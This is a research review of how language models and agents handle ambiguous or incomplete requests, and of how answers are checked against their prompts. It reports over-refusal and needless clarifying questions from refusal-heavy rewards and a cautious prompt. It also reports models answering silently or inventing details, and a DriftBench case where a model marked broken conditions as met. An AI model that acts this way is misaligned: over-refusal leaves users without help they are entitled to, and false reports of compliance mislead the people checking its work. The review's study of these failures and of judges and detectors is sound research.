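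The paper's title somewhat overstates the models' ability to recognise ambiguous questions. Without the passages, several models also labelled more than half of the clear questions as ambiguous. A model that labels most questions as ambiguous will correctly label many of the ambiguous ones, even if it is not good at distinguishing them from clear ones. Still, the models' judgements differ greatly from their behaviour.

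Newer models ask more often when they can't proceed without an answer. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 48 computer tasks, each in one complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or the restrictions on the agent were either unclear or missing. In a file-counting task, the agent was asked for a line count in the complete version, asked for a suitable summary when the goal was unclear, and told only which file to use when the goal was missing. The researchers tested five models, each in four agent programs, for a total of 20,160 runs.

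| Version of the task | Runs that succeeded | Runs that asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.5% | – |
| Goal unclear | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context unclear | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Restrictions unclear | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Restrictions missing | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Success required the agent to finish the task and obey every restriction, including any missing from the prompt. When the prompt left out the restrictions, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks but broke a hidden rule every time. This shows that agents rarely ask about permission when nothing stops them from continuing. Breaking these rules isn't unfaithful to the prompt, because an agent can't follow a rule it has never seen, and asking about every conceivable rule would be impractical.

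The success rates for the other incomplete versions partly reflect the test's design, because agents that asked a question received no reply. How often agents asked also depended on the program running the model. Across the incomplete versions, they asked an average of 26.6% of the time with a program called NullClaw and between 8.5% and 10.7% with the other three.

Long research reports make a missing detail harder to notice. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied deep research agents, which search for sources and write long answers with citations. They collected 176 pairs of questions from the conversations of three junior researchers. In each pair, the second version added information after an unsatisfactory answer to the first. The first version most often left out the question's scope, such as the period or population, followed by technical terms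 and preferences about the answer. The team then removed the same kinds of detail from existing test questions.

The table shows how three agents responded to the vaguest versions of the questions in the largest set.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
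| Tongyi-DR | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

These rates depend on the questions. On another set, DR Tulu-8B stated an assumption in 51.0% of cases.

On the questions in the table, the agents' scores for meeting the user's needs fell by 60–65%. Some of this loss was unavoidable, because an AI judge scored the reports against details that the agents had never seen. The citations that the researchers could check were about as accurate as before. A user could therefore verify every source in a report without discovering that it addressed the wrong question.

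In one example, the complete question asked about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question left out the operation, DR Tulu-8B wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The agents' search terms also drew less on the user's words, and more of them came from neither the question nor the documents already found. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents filled the gaps from learned knowledge.

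Stating an assumption did not improve the answers. In three of the four kinds of vague question, reports that stated one lost more of their score than reports that showed no sign of noticing the gap, possibly because the agents mainly noticed the gaps that were hardest to fill correctly. A stated assumption is still useful, because a reader who sees "assuming you mean bleeding in the lungs" knows what to correct.

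## Why training favours guessing, and how models are taught to ask

The way developers score and train models may explain why models so often answer an incomplete question instead of asking for the missing information. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Guessing like this is the best strategy on a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply.

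### How scoring rewards a guess

If a model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess on such a test earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being the right birthday, so even a random guess scores slightly better on average than "I don't know".

Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs *c* points. A guess then earns, on average,

$$p-c(1-p),$$

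which is more than zero only if

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the required confidence, *t*, in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The model needs this information because how cautious it should be depends on the penalty. With a penalty of 1 point, it should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 9 points, only if it is more than 90% sure. (They give the penalty for 75% confidence as 2 points, but their formula gives 3.)

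Few tests work this way. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the team examined mark answers simply as right or wrong, and give no credit for saying "I don't know" or asking for clarification.

Scoring only partly explains guessing, because models also learn to produce plausible falsehoods in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model whose probabilities closely match its training text will make some false statements even if all the text is true. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could prevent these errors by teaching the model to say "I don't know", but a model that did so would score worse on most benchmarks.

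Their theory excludes questions whose answer depends on something outside the prompt, such as whether a user who asks about "phones" means landlines. Similar arithmetic applies if the test accepts only one answer. In the mutual fund example, 60% of users hold the Direct plan, so replying "14.72%" scores 0.6 points on average, while asking which plan the user holds scores 0. A 1-point penalty for wrong answers lowers the average for guessing to 0.2, which still beats asking. The penalty would have to exceed 1.5 points for asking to score higher, unless the test also gave credit for a good question.

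Another difficulty is that reinforcement learning on checkable answers usually uses only problems that have an answer. Penalising wrong answers would teach a model to hold back on problems that are too hard for it, but not on problems that nobody could solve. If a number seems to be missing from a training problem, the model has overlooked it or doesn't need it. Training only on such problems gives a model no reason to learn that the user may have left something out.

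### Reasoning models and incomplete problems

In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed a necessary number from each of 582 school mathematics problems. The table shows how often some of the models they tested pointed out the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the number. It also gives the average length of their replies in tokens.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Pointed out the gap | Length, incomplete problems | Length, complete problems |
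|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Yes | 55.7% | 838 | 348 |
| Gemini 1.5 | No | 54.5% | 103 | 156 |
| GPT-4o | No | 46.9% | 202 | 212 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | No | 44.0% | 219 | 246 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Yes | 24.6% | 2,302 | 519 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 16.5% | 3,246 | 1,226 |

Most of the reasoning models wrote far more than the others but pointed out the missing information less often. When asked only "What is the value of *a*?", DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2. But o1 pointed out the missing information more often than any other model in the table, so reasoning at length doesn't always have this effect.

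The models differ in many ways besides reasoning, but the two based on Qwen2.5-32B are the most closely comparable. The one trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions pointed out the gap about half as often as the ordinary one, which suggests that a habit of leaving gaps unmentioned can pass from one model to another through training examples.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, studied how reasoning models fail on incomplete maths problems. Their benchmark, CRITIC-math, has 1,311 of these problems, some without a necessary fact and others without a question. One reads only "A bicycle is traveling at 20 feet per minute."

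The researchers tested five reasoning models from early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When given a problem with a missing fact and no instruction to ask, the models asked for information in 19% to 34% of cases. Telling them to ask if necessary raised the rate to between 44% and 56%.

The researchers could also read the chains of thought of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Plus. When these models answered despite a missing fact, they had identified the need to ask in 19% to 28% of the chains. When the question was missing, over 90% of the chains behind failed replies contained an invented one, which Huang and colleagues classify as instruction inconsistency. These figures are approximate because AI judges produced them.

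### Teaching models to refuse

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested four small open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning, which neither of the studies above did. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, rewarding only right answers. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know.

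After this training, all four models refused fewer unanswerable questions on each of three test sets. On one set of mathematics problems, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%. This is the most direct evidence that training on answers alone makes models worse at handling incomplete problems.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for refusing to answer them. The table compares the two kinds of training on the same set of unanswerable problems and on two sets of ordinary ones. The first figure in each cell is for answer-only training and the second is for the mixture.

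| Model | Unanswerable problems refused | GSM8K (grade school) solved | AMC 2023 (competition) solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The mixture worked for three of the four models. The smallest model did not learn to refuse until unanswerable problems made up at least 30% of the training set. The AMC test has 40 problems, so its scores are less certain than those for GSM8K.

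The reward itself may encourage too many refusals. Let *q* be the probability that a problem is unanswerable, and *p* the model's chance of solving it if it is answerable. Answering earns (1 − *q*)*p* on average and refusing earns *q*, so refusing is better when

$$q>\frac{p}{1+p}.$$

The model should refuse an easy problem with *p* = 0.9 only if *q*, the chance that the problem is unanswerable, is above 47%, but it should refuse a hard one with *p* = 0.1 if *q* is above 9%. The model therefore has an incentive to refuse hard problems that it could sometimes solve. If the training set has no unanswerable problems, *q* is always zero and refusing never raises the expected reward.

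The tests can't fully show whether the models refused too often, because all the answerable questions were about mathematics. After the mixed training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, but it may also have begun to refuse factual questions that it could answer.

Models can also learn to ask from examples. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, which had only been pretrained, on about 10,800 DeepSeek-R1 replies, made up of correct answers to complete problems and clarifying questions about incomplete ones. They trained one version on the final replies alone and another on the chains of thought as well. The table compares both versions with the official Qwen3-8B on the easier part of CRITIC-math.

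| Version | Asked when a fact was missing | Asked when the question was missing | Asked about complete problems | Complete problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final replies only | 78.4% | 94.9% | 4.1% | 73.4% |
| Replies and reasoning | 57.4% | 62.8% | 1.2% | 80.8% |
| Official Qwen3-8B | 51.6% | 50.4% | 0.0% | 97.5% |

The version that asked most often solved the fewest complete problems. It asked questions on only 4.1% of those problems, so needless questions can't account for most of the gap. The official model had much more extensive training, so the results don't show that learning to ask made the others worse at mathematics.

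### Five ways to answer an incomplete question

A clarifying question is often more useful than a refusal. Huang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how many 60-centimetre tiles to buy for a living room 6 metres long, but doesn't give the room's width. "I don't know" would be an honest reply, but it wouldn't help the user work out the number.

In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed a training method that sorts replies to incomplete problems into five types and rewards some honest replies more than others. The replies in the table are illustrative.

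| Type of reply | Reply to the tile question | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the missing fact | How wide is the room? | 1.0 |
| Answers conditionally | You need 10 tiles for each row. Divide the width by 60 cm and round up to find the number of rows. | 0.6 |
| Refuses | There isn't enough information to answer. | 0.3 |
| States an assumption | Assuming the room is square, you need 100 tiles. | −0.3 |
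| Makes a silent assumption | You need 100 tiles. | −1.0 |

The researchers chose these values to express a preference, and the order is debatable. Someone who knows the room is 4 metres wide can use the conditional reply at once to work out that they need seven rows, or 70 tiles. A reply that states its assumption that the room is square gives the right answer to anyone with a square room, so it is arguably more helpful than a refusal, at least when the assumption is likely to be right. A reply can also combine types, for example by explaining the calculation and then asking for the width.

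Tong and colleagues turned ordinary competition problems into 120,000 incomplete ones for training. A language model separated each original problem into background, conditions and a question, then wrote the solution as a graph showing which conditions each step needed. It then altered or removed a condition that the solution depended on and rewrote the problem so that the text still read naturally.

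In one problem, a student gains 5 points for each right answer in a ten-question contest and loses 2 for each wrong one. She answers every question and scores 29, so she must have got seven right. The altered version omits the point values and keeps only the fact that right answers add points and wrong ones subtract them. A model that still gives a number has to invent those values.

An automatic filter removed altered problems that still had a definite answer. The filter agreed with experts on 93% of the 556 candidates they had also labelled.

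Some of the problems are less clearly incomplete. One defines [*n*] as the sum of the factors of *n*, but only for numbers below 10, and asks for 11. The strict reply is that the definition doesn't cover 11. Many users would probably want the model to extend the definition and answer 28, ideally noting that it had done so.

### Results of the new reward

The researchers started with versions of Qwen3 that had undergone supervised fine-tuning on some of their data, then compared three kinds of reinforcement learning. One used only complete problems, and another rewarded "I don't know" on incomplete ones. The third, the new method, used the five-level reward, and about 30% of the problems in its training set were incomplete.

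They tested the models on MPB, a separate set of 274 incomplete problems. GPT-5 sorted each reply into one of the five types, which earned 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0 points in the order of the table above. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Training | MPB score | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.81 | 83.69% | 75.20% | 37.08% |
| Complete problems only | 8.66 | 93.85% | 93.40% | 64.58% |
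| Reward for refusing | 48.72 | 88.02% | 92.40% | 63.33% |
| Five-level reward | 51.73 | 91.50% | 92.60% | 64.16% |

Training only on complete problems made the model much better at mathematics but lowered its MPB score by 14 points. The five-level reward reversed that fall, but lowered the model's score by 2.35 percentage points on GSM8K and by less than one point on the other two mathematics tests.

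Qwen3-14B followed the same pattern, with its MPB score falling from 29.20 to 5.29 after answer-only training. But Llama 3.1 8B's score rose slightly, from 3.28 to 6.18. It had not previously been fine-tuned on incomplete problems, so it had little ability to handle them that the training could weaken. Answer-only training can weaken a model's handling of incomplete problems, but a low score may also mean the model never learned to handle them.

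The new reward works only modestly better than simple refusal training. A model that refused every MPB problem would score 50, so 51.73 is only slightly better than constant refusal. A model would gain the same three points over refusal training by asking a question instead of refusing in about 6% of cases, or some 16 problems. The lead was larger for Qwen3-14B, which scored 57.20 with the new reward and 49.43 with refusal training.

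The benchmark also uses the same five types as the reward and ranks them in the same order, so it favours a model trained with that reward over one trained only to refuse. When the researchers counted refusals on another set of unanswerable problems, the model trained only to refuse did so 95.2% of the time, compared with 91.3% for the model trained with the reward. Human labels agreed with GPT-5's in at least 95% of sampled replies. This shows that the labels are reliable, but not that users would prefer higher-scoring replies.

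In a shorter experiment, raising the proportion of incomplete problems from 10% to 50% increased the MPB score from 28.28 to 53.19 but lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 92.49% to 82.10%. The method covers only the model's first reply, so it doesn't teach the model how to use the answer to its question.

### When a question is worth asking

A question takes up the user's time, and the user may not know the answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured how much asking helps in software tasks. They removed details from descriptions of real programming problems and let a model ask questions before a coding agent started work. GPT-5 played the user and answered from the full description. The table shows the share of 250 tasks on which the agent's code passed all the tests.

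| Model asking the questions | Average number of questions | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| None, with the full description | – | 41.6% |

The researchers trained CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters, to ask useful questions. It asked about 40% fewer questions than GPT-5 and solved three more tasks, too small a difference to show that its questions led to better code.

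Its training rewarded questions that were specific to the problem, asked for new and useful information, and could be answered by the user. Asking for the error message meets these conditions better than asking what order internal components run in. When the researchers removed the reward for questions that the user could answer, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely above the rate with no questions at all.

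Even CLARITI asked many questions that the simulated user couldn't answer, because the full description contained the answers to only about 37% of its questions. A real user might know more or less than the description says.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the model's best assumption is right with probability *p*, a wrong assumption costs the user *L* minutes, and a question costs *k* minutes. If the user can answer with probability *r*, asking is worthwhile when

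$$r(1-p)L>k.$$

If a wrong assumption wastes an hour and a question takes three minutes, a model should ask when it is less than 95% sure of its assumption, provided the user can always answer. If the user can answer only 37% of the time, the model should ask only when it is less than about 86% sure. Stating the assumption openly also makes asking less necessary, because a user who notices a mistake early loses less time.

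### OpenAI's guidance on unclear requests

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version included the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". OpenAI said at the time that users and developers could override most of the document's guidelines.

The guideline allows a model to reply with a stated assumption, whereas Tong and colleagues' reward penalises this. The difference matters for everyday requests, which nearly always leave something out, because a model that asked about every missing detail would be tiresome to use.

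The April 2025 version gives an example of a harmful assumption, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the model deletes all the files. OpenAI (2025) advises models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions where appropriate. Deleting files may be impossible to undo, so the model should ask first even if it is fairly sure what the user meant. If it only plans to sort the files into folders, it can say so and go ahead, because the user can easily move them back.

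## Checking an answer against its prompt

A stated assumption helps only if someone reads it. Companies that run models at scale can't have people read every answer, so they also use automatic checks. The table lists the main checks and the kinds of inconsistency each can detect.

| Check | What it examines | Context | Instruction | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment checker | Each claim, against the source | Yes | No | No |
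| AI judge | The answer and whatever else the judge receives | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trained detector | The answer and the prompt | Yes | Yes, less reliably | Yes |
| Attention signals | How much the model attended to the prompt | Sometimes | – | – |
| Repeated samples | Whether several answers agree | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |

### Testing each claim against the source

An entailment checker splits an answer into claims and tests whether the source *entails* each one, meaning that the claim must be true if the source is. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, describe a checker that runs on an ordinary graphics card. A small language model first copies out the claims. The program then divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, because the evidence for a claim may lie in one sentence or be spread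 over several pages. A classifier compares each claim *c* with every piece *k* and estimates the probability that the piece supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The claim's score is

$$s(c)=\max_k P(\text{supports}\mid k,c)-\max_k P(\text{contradicts}\mid k,c).$$

For the dulaglutide trial, "controlled blood sugar better than a placebo" should score close to 1 and "lowered patients' BMI" close to −1. "Protected patients' kidneys" should score near 0, because the source doesn't mention kidneys.

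The program combines the scores of all *n* claims into one:

$$U=1-\left(s_1\times s_2\times\dots\times s_n\right)^{1/n}.$$

It flags the answer if *U* is above 0.5, and sets *U* to 1 if any claim scores zero or less, so one clear contradiction is enough to flag an answer of any length. An unsupported addition is easier to miss in a long answer. If one claim scores 0.1 and the rest score 0.9, *U* is 0.57 for an answer with three claims but only 0.28 for one with ten.

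With Gemma 2 9B extracting the claims, the checker caught 96.1% of unfaithful news summaries, and 64.3% of its flags were correct. When the same classifier compared each whole summary with the whole article, it caught only 51.7%, but 83.3% of its flags were correct. On dialogue summaries, only about a fifth of the checker's flags were correct. Oukelmoun and colleagues did not compare it with the most similar existing checkers.

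An entailment checker tests only the claims an answer makes, so it can't detect an omission. It will probably also pass a summary that drops a 26-week limit in the source, since the claim without the limit still follows from the claim with it. The checker doesn't use the request, so it can't detect that a user wanted a translation.

### Asking an AI judge

An AI judge can look for any kind of error if it receives the request, the source and the answer. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol and five cheaper models on each kind separately. The cheaper models return only a verdict and a probability. The table gives each model's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of faulty answers flagged and the share of sound answers passed), on which guessing scores 50%.

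| Kind of inconsistency | GPT-6 Sol | Best cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Instruction | 78.9% | 71.1% |
| Logical | 77.1% | 73.3% |

GPT-6 Sol gave each verdict in about two seconds and without an explanation, so it might do better with more time to reason.

GPT-6 Sol and the cheaper Perplexity Decider scored equally on context inconsistency but had opposite weaknesses. GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% of the faulty answers and flagged 28.8% of the sound ones, while Perplexity Decider missed 31.5% and flagged 3.2%. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 answers were faulty, GPT-6 Sol would catch 94 of them and raise 259 false alarms, while Perplexity Decider would catch about 69 and raise 29. GPT-6 Sol is better if a person can review every flag, and Perplexity Decider is better if each flag blocks an answer.

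A judge's confidence is a poor guide to which verdicts need review. GPT-6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its verdicts, and those included 69% of its mistakes.

Judges also disagree with people and with each other. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), a person labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries. The best judge disagreed with that person on 10–14% of sentences, depending on the data, and the weakest on up to 29%. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a narrow difference between two models disappeared when a stronger judge scored the same responses. The Constraint Score can be high for an answer that breaks an explicit exclusion, and the AI judge in DriftBench missed outright violations that people found.

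Locating an error is harder than noticing that one exists. *C2-Faith* (2026) tests older models as judges, using chains of thought with a corrupted step. DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged 94.7% of the corrupted chains, but also 29.6% of the unaltered ones. The best model at locating the exact step was o4-mini, which found it in 68.0% of cases.

### Training a detector on labelled errors

A developer can instead train a smaller model to recognise particular errors, as with the step-level reward models used in mathematics. To build *HAD*, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o insert errors of 11 types into correct answers. They then trained Qwen2.5 14B on about 90,000 examples to name the type of error, mark the words responsible and correct them.

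On a test set built the same way and checked by people, the detector correctly judged whether an answer contained an error in 89.1% of cases, compared with 63.1% for GPT-4o. Identifying the type of error was harder. The table shows the detector's scores out of 100 for six types. Each score combines the share of its labels that were correct with the share of errors it found.

| Kind of inconsistency | Type of error | Score |
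|---|---|---|
| Context | Unsupported information | 84.8 |
| Context | Contradiction of the supplied text | 71.4 |
| Context | Omission | 70.7 |
| Instruction | Wrong type of task | 63.1 |
| Instruction | Broken requirement, such as length or format | 47.1 |
| Logical | Contradiction or flawed reasoning in the answer | 74.5 |

The 89.1% is weak evidence of how well the detector catches errors that models make by themselves. On FaithBench, a separate collection of summaries, its balanced accuracy was 51.9%, hardly better than guessing. A version trained only to give a yes-or-no verdict reached 57.7%. The detector also marks only one faulty passage per answer, so a user who fixes that passage may leave others in place.

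### Warning signs from attention and repeated samples

Some checks look for signs that a model is unreliable instead of reading its answer for errors. One sign is that the model attends mostly to its own output. As *LEMON* (2026) explains, a method called Lookback Lens averages the attention that each new token gives to prompt tokens, $\bar A_p$, and to earlier answer tokens, $\bar A_r$. It then calculates

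$$\rho=\frac{\bar A_p}{\bar A_p+\bar A_r}.$$

If a 1,000-token prompt receives 60% of the attention and 100 answer tokens receive the other 40%, the average attention per token is 0.0006 for the prompt and 0.004 for the answer, so ρ is 0.13. Equal attention to every token would give 0.5. A low value suggests possible context inconsistency.

This normally requires access to the model's internal calculations, but a second, smaller model can process the finished answer and supply its own attention patterns instead. In *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026), adding such signals significantly improved detection in 6 of 12 combinations of dataset and model, and never made it significantly worse. The signal is indirect, because attending to a passage doesn't always mean following it, as the GPT-2 experiments showed.

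Another sign is that a model gives different answers to the same prompt. *Semantic entropy*, one of the methods that Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) review in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, groups sampled answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. In its simplest form, if a share $p_i$ of the samples falls in group *i*, the entropy is

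$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i.$$

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. The method needs no source text and can respond to any kind of inconsistency, but it doesn't show which kind occurred. Disagreement may also mean that the prompt has several correct answers, as when some samples give the Direct plan's return and others the Regular plan's.

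Like majority voting, the method fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama 3 8B gave identical answers in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looks only at answers to which models assigned a high probability. Among these, agreement between samples ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 53.5% of the time for a Mistral model and 51.6% for a Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing.

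No method is best for every task, because their weaknesses differ. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) finds that comparing an answer with evidence works well when there is a reference text, but uncertainty and internal signals work better on school mathematics.

### When a correct figure answers another question

An answer can match its source but address a different question from the one asked, as in the mutual fund studies. In exploratory runs by Yadav and colleagues, a program checked whether every percentage quoted in an answer appeared in the data. It passed 31 of 35 answers that misled monthly investors.

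The researchers then had GPT-6.1 Sol judge 162 answers from their test with vaguely named data. Of these, 96 were wrong and 61 were acceptable. Among the wrong answers, 44 put the user's label on a figure that measured something else, and 52 answered a different reading of the question without saying so. The researchers varied whether they told the judge what the user meant, showed it the data, and gave it a dictionary that defined each field.

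| Information given with the question and answer | Mislabelled figures identified (of 44) | Wrong answers passed (of 96) | Acceptable answers rejected (of 61) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's meaning | 14 | 18 | 15 |
| User's meaning and data | 17 | 43 | 15 |
| User's meaning, data and dictionary | 40 | 0 | 23 |
| Data | 23 | 53 | 15 |
| Data and dictionary | 40 | 42 | 17 |

Giving the judge the data without definitions seems to have made it pass more wrong answers, though this effect came from a few questions and the researchers noticed it only after the test. The dictionary had a much clearer effect. If it defines "growth" as a change in total assets, the judge can tell that growth isn't a net inflow.

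The last row is closest to ordinary use, because a deployed judge has no record of what the user meant. The judge in that row passed 42 wrong answers, all of which relied on one interpretation of a vague question without stating it. Each one answered the question as written, so catching them would require a rule that every answer must state its interpretation. Yadav and colleagues did not test such a rule.

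They also tested a prompt meant to prevent the errors, which told gpt-oss-20b to state what the question asked for and what each data field measured before answering. Wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53, mostly because the model asked the user a question in 33 cases instead of 1. But plainly correct answers fell from 11 to 0. When the data was clearly labelled and no question was necessary, the model still asked a question in 21 of 53 cases. The prompt increased the model's caution more than its accuracy, and it was tested on only this model.

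### Why refusals distort the scores

A model that answers every question with "not mentioned in the text" never invents anything, so it can get a perfect faithfulness score while being useless. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili measured this effect in *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) by hiding invented facts in a long text based on Balzac's novels. Some questions had answers in the text, and others tested whether the model would say that the information was missing. They compared an ordinary prompt with a stricter one that told models not to make anything up.

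The table shows the change from the ordinary prompt to the stricter one when the text filled each model's context.

| Model | Faithfulness | Stated facts found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 73% → 90% | 89% → 72% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84% → 87% | 99% → 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% → 86% | 99% → 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78% → 77% | 68% → 67% |

GPT-5 mini's faithfulness score rose by 17 points, but its score for finding facts fell by the same amount. Its score on questions that required an inference also fell, from 88% to 68%. Judged by faithfulness alone, this would look like a clear improvement. The loss isn't inevitable, since DeepSeek became slightly more faithful and still found nearly every fact.

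Some metrics have the opposite fault and penalize refusals. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* notes that RAGAS, a standard measure of faithfulness, counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported claim because the source doesn't contain that sentence. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) avoids both faults by counting correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

### PRISM and trade-offs among remedies

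A remedy can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. In *PRISM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on a 9,448-item benchmark that measures four kinds of error separately: wrong knowledge, missing knowledge, faulty reasoning and failure to follow instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average error rate (13.9%), but Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rates for reasoning (17.2%) and following instructions (10.9%).

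The team tested remedies on Llama 3.1 8B. The first row below gives the model's error rates with one worked example in the prompt, and the other rows show the change from those rates in percentage points.

| Version | Wrong knowledge | Missing knowledge | Instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, one example | 43.15% | 11.95% | 35.28% | 94.99% |
| Three examples | −0.11 | −0.16 | −0.25 | −0.18 |
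| Instruction-tuned model | −4.54 | −0.17 | −1.52 | +0.18 |
| Fine-tuned on reasoning | +23.87 | +17.61 | +26.59 | −5.90 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that no remedy gave stable improvements across all four kinds. Three examples did lower every rate, but by amounts too small to matter. The instruction-tuned model's loss in mathematics is equally slight, since 0.18 points is one problem in 559. The evidence for a serious trade-off therefore comes from a single fine-tuning run on worked solutions to school mathematics problems. That run shows that narrow training can damage a small model, but it doesn't show that better reasoning always makes a model worse at following instructions.

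The benchmark separates the kinds of error less cleanly than its design suggests. Its 2,995 reasoning items include 1,117 on summarising, simplifying or extracting information from text, where many failures would be context inconsistencies. Its instruction items include 300 mathematics problems. The hallucination rate is 100 minus the score, so a dull summary that earns four points out of five counts as 20% hallucination.

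### What a user can check quickly

A user with one important question doesn't need a benchmark. They can ask the model to begin its answer with four short items and compare each with what they wrote:

- **The question, restated with its conditions.** A missing exclusion or a more familiar question is easier to notice in one sentence than in a long answer.
- **The inputs.** The user can compare each number or fact with the prompt, and see whether the model added any.
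- **The units.** These show whether "4,250" means dollars or thousands of dollars.
- **The assumptions.** These show which gaps the model filled and how.

Yadav and colleagues propose labelling every figure with the interpretation behind it, but have not tested the idea. The user still has to check the answer itself, because a model can restate a request correctly, violate some of its conditions and then mark those conditions as met, as happened in DriftBench.

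For the fund question, the answer might open with "Annual return of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund over three years, in per cent, assuming the Direct plan and a single lump sum." An investor who holds the Regular plan would see that the answer assumes the wrong plan before reaching the number.
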